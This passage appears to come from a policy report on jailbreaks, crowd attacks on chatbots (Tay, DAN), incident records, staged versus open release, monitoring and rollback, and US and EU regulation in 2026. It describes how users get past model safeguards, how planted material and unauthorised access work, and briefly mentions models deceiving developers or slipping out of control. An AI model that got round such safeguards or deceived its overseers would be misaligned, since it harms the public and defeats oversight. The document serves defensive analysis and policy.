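Anthropic's test of its classifiers in February 2025 shows how rough the assumptions are. Four entrants passed all eight levels in about 3,700 hours, or one for every 925 hours. At that rate, testers who had spent 3,000 hours on the earlier prototype would have had only a 4% chance of finding nothing, yet they found no universal jailbreak. The prototype was stricter, and its testers needed answers to ten questions instead of eight. The rate also wasn't constant, since all four successes came in the last two days.

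Developers can partly make up for the difference in scale. A model may refuse a request almost every time and still answer it occasionally. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability, p, of getting an answer to each of many requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They converted each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest score tended to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. By extending the line, a developer can estimate the highest probability of an answer to any request in a much larger set.

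In one study, 86% of misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability when 900 requests were used to predict the worst of 90,000. Such forecasts could warn a developer of a failure that has not yet happened in testing. But the method assumes that the public's requests will resemble the test requests, and the study used attackers who did not adapt. Neither condition holds once someone posts a new trick on a forum and others improve it.

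### What the record leaves out

The table depends heavily on what reporters noticed. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) traces how a harm reaches a public database. Someone must detect it, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and tell others, and then the database must pick up the report and accept it. A case is among the most likely to get through if an American chatbot says something shocking, the screenshot goes viral and the company issues a statement. Tay fits that description almost perfectly. A slow or scattered harm to people far from the English-language press is much less likely to be recorded.

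The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked it in 2026. Most of its 5,866 submissions came from 123 named contributors, and most contributors seem to have sent in articles they happened to read. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories automatically, held 9,218 incidents. The two collections draw on much the same news, so much of the sixfold difference comes from how each one gathers and groups stories.

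Entries also vary in how many conversations they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few summarised large numbers of cases.

The database can show that a kind of failure has happened, often in useful detail, and can give a minimum for how often, but it cannot show whether AI systems are becoming easier to exploit. If it records 10 incidents among 10 million users one year and 40 among 100 million the next, the count has quadrupled but the rate has fallen from 1 per million users to 0.4. Even that comparison works only if people were equally likely to report an incident in both years.

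The recorded cases are probably not representative. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that the press prefers surprising or controversial incidents, and that only a very small fraction of the incidents it covers reach the database. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI raises the number of reports, but individual failures get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that this drop in coverage is probably much the stronger effect. If so, the tenth jailbreak of a given kind is far less likely to be recorded than the first.

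Large, familiar companies also attract more reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. That may have more to do with how many people use and write about ChatGPT than with how often it fails.

Evidence of coordination also disappears because 4chan deletes old threads. *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020) explains that the site removes older threads as new ones arrive, keeps them in an archive for seven days and then deletes them permanently. Independent copies exist, but they have gaps. Hine and colleagues could not save about 6% of the /pol/ threads they tried to collect for *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, apparently because moderators had already removed them. The missing threads had a median of about 20 posts, compared with 7 for those that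 survived. Since 4chan forbids explicit calls for raids, the threads that would best prove coordination may be among the most likely to go missing.

The surviving data still allow a rough estimate of a crowd's size. In the same study, /pol/ threads that reached the board's limit of 300 posts had a median of 134 different posters. The thread about Tay drew 315 replies, so if it was typical, more than a hundred people posted in it. Others may have followed its instructions without posting.

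Companies could fill many of these gaps from their own logs, but they have little obligation to publish those logs. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law require that some serious incidents be reported to the authorities, but not that the reports be made public.

This leaves companies free to describe an attack as they like. Microsoft first pointed to users' role in the Tay incident, and Musk did the same with Grok's antisemitic posts. The companies admitted their own faults only later. The early statements were partly true, but they drew attention to the users rather than the companies.

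Jailbreakers and reporters are tempted to do the opposite and exaggerate an attack's size or success. The press did this with Operation Google, and Pliny may have done so with Fable 5. A company that really was raided can answer doubts about the attack by publishing the number of accounts involved and the times of their messages, without naming anyone. If the raid began on 4chan, the company has little more than a week to save the thread as well.

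## The debate over how to release AI systems

A company's testers find only a few of the faults that the public will find, so it matters who gets a system first and what the company can still change afterwards. Researchers have argued about these questions since 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model that would now seem very weak.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

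Between these steps, OpenAI gave four research partners early access to study the larger versions, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Researchers at Cornell showed people fake news stories picked from the models' best output. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, similar to real New York Times articles. OpenAI therefore had some evidence that releasing the largest version would add little to the danger from fake news.

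OpenAI also watched forums where people organise disinformation and abuse. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the first release. If they are right, a company that announces that its model is too dangerous to publish may attract people who want to misuse it.

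One objection was that others could build a similar model. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 during the nine months. One student decided not to publish after talking to other researchers, but another group did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI conceded that secrecy would not stop motivated people. Grover's developers, who had built a similar model, argued that releasing large text generators would help defenders, because such models are good at recognising machine-written text. OpenAI replied that publication also helps people who want to misuse a model, and that no detector is perfect. OpenAI's own detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2.

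OpenAI found minimal misuse of GPT-2, but this is weak evidence that the delay helped. There may have been little to prevent, and skilled groups would not have discussed their plans on public forums. GPT-2's release also differed from most staged releases today. Apart from the partners, everyone got each new, more powerful version on the same day, and OpenAI could not recall a version once people had downloaded it.

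### Structured access, Galactica and ChatGPT

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers keep powerful models on their own computers and let people use them remotely. The developer would limit what users could do and stop them from getting round the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. This gives the developer far more control than publishing the model does. It is a weaker defence against forums like those that shared the DAN jailbreak, because users can jailbreak a model by typing prompts into the interface the developer provides, without modifying or reverse-engineering anything.

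Meta and OpenAI responded differently when the public found faults in AI systems they released in November 2022. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific text, with a public demo. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that Meta withdrew the demo within three days, after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and within weeks Reddit users were sharing DAN, a prompt meant to bypass its restrictions. OpenAI kept ChatGPT online and corrected it over time.

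ChatGPT's success does not show that Meta gave up too soon, because the two systems had different purposes. Invented facts are a worse fault in a tool for scientists than in a general chatbot, and Meta could not have fixed them in a few days. OpenAI's corrections were also slow at first. In Shen and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks from online forums worked almost as well on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version.

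Solaiman, who had led the work on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, placed the ways of releasing a system on a scale from closed to open. The last column of the table adds what each level means for a developer facing a hostile crowd.

| Level | Example | What the maker can do after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Google's Imagen | The public has nothing to attack |
| Gradual or staged | GPT-2 | Delay the next stage |
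| Hosted on the maker's website or app | Midjourney | Change the model, block accounts or withdraw it |
| Available to other programs through an interface (API) | GPT-3 | The same, though users can build more with it |
| Downloadable | Meta's OPT-175B | Very little, because users can remove the filters |
| Fully open, including training data | BLOOM | Very little |

Solaiman warned that a staged release fails if the system leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman still thought that restricting access created a useful barrier, while noting that a company can't fully monitor whether approved users share their screens or logins. The Discord group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 exposed the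 same weakness.

### Vetted access first

The best argument for starting with a vetted group is that defenders get time to prepare. Anthropic's Glasswing partners used that time to find thousands of software flaws, and later attackers can't use the ones they repaired. If something goes wrong, the company also knows who had access and can withdraw access from a few organisations without affecting millions of people.

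Vetting users delays jailbreaks, since a forum can't refine prompts for a model that none of its members can use. It also makes it harder for a crowd to teach the system bad behaviour. But it increases the appeal of unauthorised access, and it doesn't stop people without accounts from planting false material online, which a vetted user's chatbot may find and repeat.

Whoever chooses the early testers also gains power. A company may favour friendly testers, and testers may avoid embarrassing findings to keep their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access. This would reduce both problems, though the board would also need to keep out people likely to leak the model.

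### Early public release with fast correction

Supporters of early release argue that a company's testers can't imitate the public, which is large enough to find faults in a day that the testers would miss in months. They think it is better to find these faults while the model is still weak, and to correct them before a more capable model arrives. Peter Lee of Microsoft made much the same argument after Tay.

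This position limits how long each jailbreak works rather than preventing attacks by prompting, so it succeeds only if the maker can correct the system faster than people can copy the method. Anthropic had a new classifier ready less than three weeks after Amazon reported its technique for Fable 5, far faster than OpenAI responded to DAN. Early release also lets users teach a system bad behavior unless the maker keeps learning separate from deployment. It does nothing about planted material, but it removes most of the reason to steal access.

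The position is most convincing when the harm is small and reversible. A rude reply in a private chat does little damage, and the company can fix the cause. But a sexual picture of a real person stays in circulation even after the company has fixed the generator. If a model could help someone build a weapon, even one success might be unacceptable, however quickly the company reacted.

### Open weights

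Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders study it properly. Solaiman notes that more open systems are easier to audit, and that closed ones concentrate power in a few rich companies. Publishing the weights also means that nobody can remotely switch off the copies people have downloaded. When the US government ordered Fable 5 offline in June 2026, users abroad lost access overnight, which would not have happened with a model on their own computers.

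Open weights are the weakest of the four positions against hostile crowds. Users can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak, and the maker can't monitor them or repair their copies. Licences that forbid harmful uses are hard to enforce for the same reason. Anyone who connects such a model to the web is still exposed to planted material. One advantage is that a copy on someone's own computer doesn't learn from strangers or post under the maker's name, so a crowd can't manipulate it as people manipulated Tay. That risk returns if a company builds a public chatbot from the model.

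Open models also limit what the other three positions can achieve. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, a downloadable model would have matched its hacking skills by October or November.

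Staging a release therefore delays the risk by months rather than removing it. The delay is valuable if defenders use the time, as the Glasswing partners did, but much less so if the only plan is to keep the model secret.

The gap also affects which jailbreaks are worth blocking. Blocking a technique like the Amazon researchers' achieves little if an open-weight model can produce the same results, as Anthropic found Kimi K2.7 could. As open models improve, companies could reasonably relax some older restrictions and concentrate on limiting what only the newest models can do.

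### Government approval before release

Under the fourth position, a company would need permission before releasing a powerful model. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models. A common rule would also protect a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI itself once openly advocated licences for powerful models.

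Requiring approval before release can delay attacks by prompting and force a company to fix known faults first, but it can't guarantee that forum users won't find new ones afterwards. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet within three days officials considered a new finding serious enough to take the model offline. Approval would do little about planted material, much of which appears after the inspection. It could require better protection against stolen access, but it would not have ensured that Anthropic's contractors were trustworthy.

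The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a requirement for testing before release works only to the extent that the government's testers at CAISI have the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers.

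Political abuse is a more serious worry. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives hypothetical examples in which an administration gives one political party early access to a new model but not the other, or holds back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. The think tank is a longstanding opponent of the administration, but the danger exists under any government that can approve models in secret, which is why the think tank wants mandatory disclosure and court review.

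The table summarises how the positions compare on the four points of attack.

| Position | Learning from users | Prompting | Planted material | Unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access first | Mostly prevents it during the first stage | Delays it | Leaves it untouched | Makes it more attractive |
| Early public release | Leaves it untouched unless the maker separates learning | Shortens the life of each jailbreak | Leaves it untouched | Removes most of the motive |
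| Open weights | Prevents it for private copies | Makes jailbreaks unnecessary | Leaves it untouched | Removes the motive |
| Government approval | Can require separation | Delays it | Mostly leaves it untouched | Can require better security |

### Do small groups reveal anything?

Critics of staged release object that a small vetted group doesn't behave like the public. Microsoft tested Tay with selected users, who did not exploit it as /pol/ users did. In 2023 it gave DALL-E 3 to a selected group about a week before everyone else, and 4chan's propaganda campaign began within two days of the full release. People who value their early access have good reason to behave well, and they have less to gain from shocking an audience that can't yet join in.

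The objection is right about what the first stage reveals, but staging can still limit the damage. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would trigger a serious fault, and that the maker opens the system to 1,000 people, then 100,000, then 10 million. The chance that the first group reveals the fault is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 10%

The second group would almost certainly reveal the fault, after about ten cases. If the maker had released the system straight to 10 million users, there could have been about 1,000 cases. If the first group is so well behaved that nobody in it triggers the fault, the maker learns nothing from that group, but the group also does no harm.

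This reply depends on the second group resembling the public. A company that keeps adding vetted professionals will learn little at any stage. It would learn more by admitting people at random from a waiting list and, separately, paying skilled attackers to try to break the system. The company also has to notice the ten cases and fix the fault before the third stage, because new users could immediately use any jailbreak that someone has already posted.

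Limiting the number of users does not always limit the number of victims. The people in the 4chan thread that produced the fake images of Taylor Swift were a tiny fraction of those who eventually saw them. Developers of systems that make pictures or post in public need to restrict what the systems output as well as who can use them.

### Controls inside a staged release

The simplest control is a limit on use. Solaiman describes a common method called the token bucket. Each user has a supply of tokens that refills at a set rate, and every request uses some. OpenAI limited its image generator DALL-E 2 this way. Such a limit slows down one person much more than a crowd. At 100 requests a day, a lone attacker needs 100 days to make 10,000 attempts, but 1,000 forum members can make 100,000 in a day. A company facing a crowd also needs a limit for the whole system, or a rule that slows down similar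 requests from different accounts.

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get and let a company restrict some users without affecting the rest, which Anthropic could not do when the June 2026 order barred foreigners. But stricter checks would exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and the company would hold more sensitive data. It makes sense to require stricter checks for the most dangerous abilities rather than for every chat.

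Companies can prevent most attacks like the one people remember from Tay by separating training from deployment, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, as long as someone checks the data before training a later model on it.

Monitoring works best when it covers both the system and the places where people discuss it. Solaiman recommends logging each user's inputs to track trends in harmful behaviour, and OpenAI watched forums during GPT-2's release. Anthropic has promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the US government and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently.

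The company's ability to trace a jailbreak also depends on how long it keeps its records. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. In the 2023 study of jailbreak forums, even the small families of prompts lasted 42 days on average. If Anthropic learned of such a jailbreak only on its last day, it would already have deleted the records of the first 12 days, which hold the best evidence of who started it. Keeping records longer would help investigators, but a leak would then expose more innocent users' conversations.

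Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. Anthropic does this in part when Fable 5's classifiers pass a blocked request to an older model. Google can counter planted material by lowering a page in its search results or removing it, without changing the model. A company should prepare its rollback before release, since it may have only minutes to decide during an attack. None of these measures works on model weights that people have already downloaded.

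The weakest part of current practice is how developers decide to move to the next stage of a release. OpenAI gave reasons for publishing the full GPT-2, including minimal evidence of misuse and what it had learned from its partners, but it had not set a threshold in advance. In June 2026, OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly but first released it to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved a broad release about two weeks later, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress, but the public never learned what the model had to do to pass.

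A company could promise not to expand access to a model while it knows of an unfixed jailbreak that works for many tasks and gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. It could measure both properties with Anthropic's draft severity scale. The criterion can't be "no jailbreaks", because Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant. The company would have to publish the threshold before the release stage began. Otherwise, it could choose one that the model had already met.

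### The law in late 2026

In the United States, an executive order is in force and Congress is considering three proposals. The European Commission already has binding powers.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Before release | A jailbreak found after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June | In force | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | No set procedure |
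| FRONTIER Act | Proposed, revised since July | Independent reviewers, no binding federal safety standards | Government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed on 3 December | Approval required | Government could block a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government testing and binding standards | Emergency order to halt the model |
| EU AI Act | In force | No approval required | Commission can evaluate the model, restrict it and fine its provider |

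#### The executive order

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed agencies to design a voluntary framework that amounts to a staged release, with the government getting access first. The National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

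The order contains no procedure for a jailbreak found later. It tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which addresses how someone uses a jailbreak more than the jailbreak itself. It also sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, but those are flaws in the programs that AI might attack.

Nothing in that section authorises a compulsory licence. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless identified "mandatory implications" in it. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to stop Fable 5. The Center for American Progress argues that this turned the voluntary framework into a licensing system, because every developer now knows what might happen if it refuses. GPT-5.6's delayed launch supports that reading. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August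 but did not publish it, so outsiders can't tell what it requires after a jailbreak.

#### The three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

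Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte's formal support so far. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how hard it is to fit a jailbreak into a law about disasters. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them
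- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of the model
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak is not on the list, so it would count only if it led to something that is. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Mythos Discord group would probably not have counted either, because its members used the model but, as far as anyone knows, did not reach its weights.

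The July text also excludes risks from information that the public can already get in similar form, as long as the source is not an AI model of this general kind. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other AI models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. That defence would not have qualified for this exception, though what the researchers found would probably have fallen well short of a catastrophic risk anyway.

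The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to check models. A serious jailbreak found later would presumably fall under the general power to block dangerous models. A licensing law would also need a clear rule for smaller findings, because without one officials could treat every jailbreak as a reason to withdraw approval, or treat none that way.

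The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), one of its sponsors described civil penalties and emergency authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The outline also includes incident reporting. Under that wording, the government could stop a model if attackers were already using a universal jailbreak against it, but would struggle to justify doing so over the Amazon technique.

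Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose someone jailbreaks an AI agent and tells it to attack a hospital's network. The developer did not intend the attack, but the user did, so courts might have to decide whether the rule applies. If it does, companies would have a strong financial reason to fix reported jailbreaks quickly. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. With open models only months behind, several generations of models could appear in that time.

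Anthropic said in June that rules on release should become "strong regulation" that applies equally to all leading developers. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. After its experience in June, Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting sudden government orders. That aim is fair, but a law can require evidence and allow a quick appeal without making it harder to halt a release urgently.

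#### The European Commission's powers

The European Union does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

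After a serious jailbreak, the Commission could therefore run its own tests on the model before deciding whether to restrict it. This process is more orderly than a 90-minute ultimatum, but it may be too slow for a method that spreads through a forum in an afternoon. The Commission's investigation of Grok under a different law had lasted more than ten months by December. During an attack, users in Europe would still depend mainly on the provider to monitor the model and be willing to roll it back.
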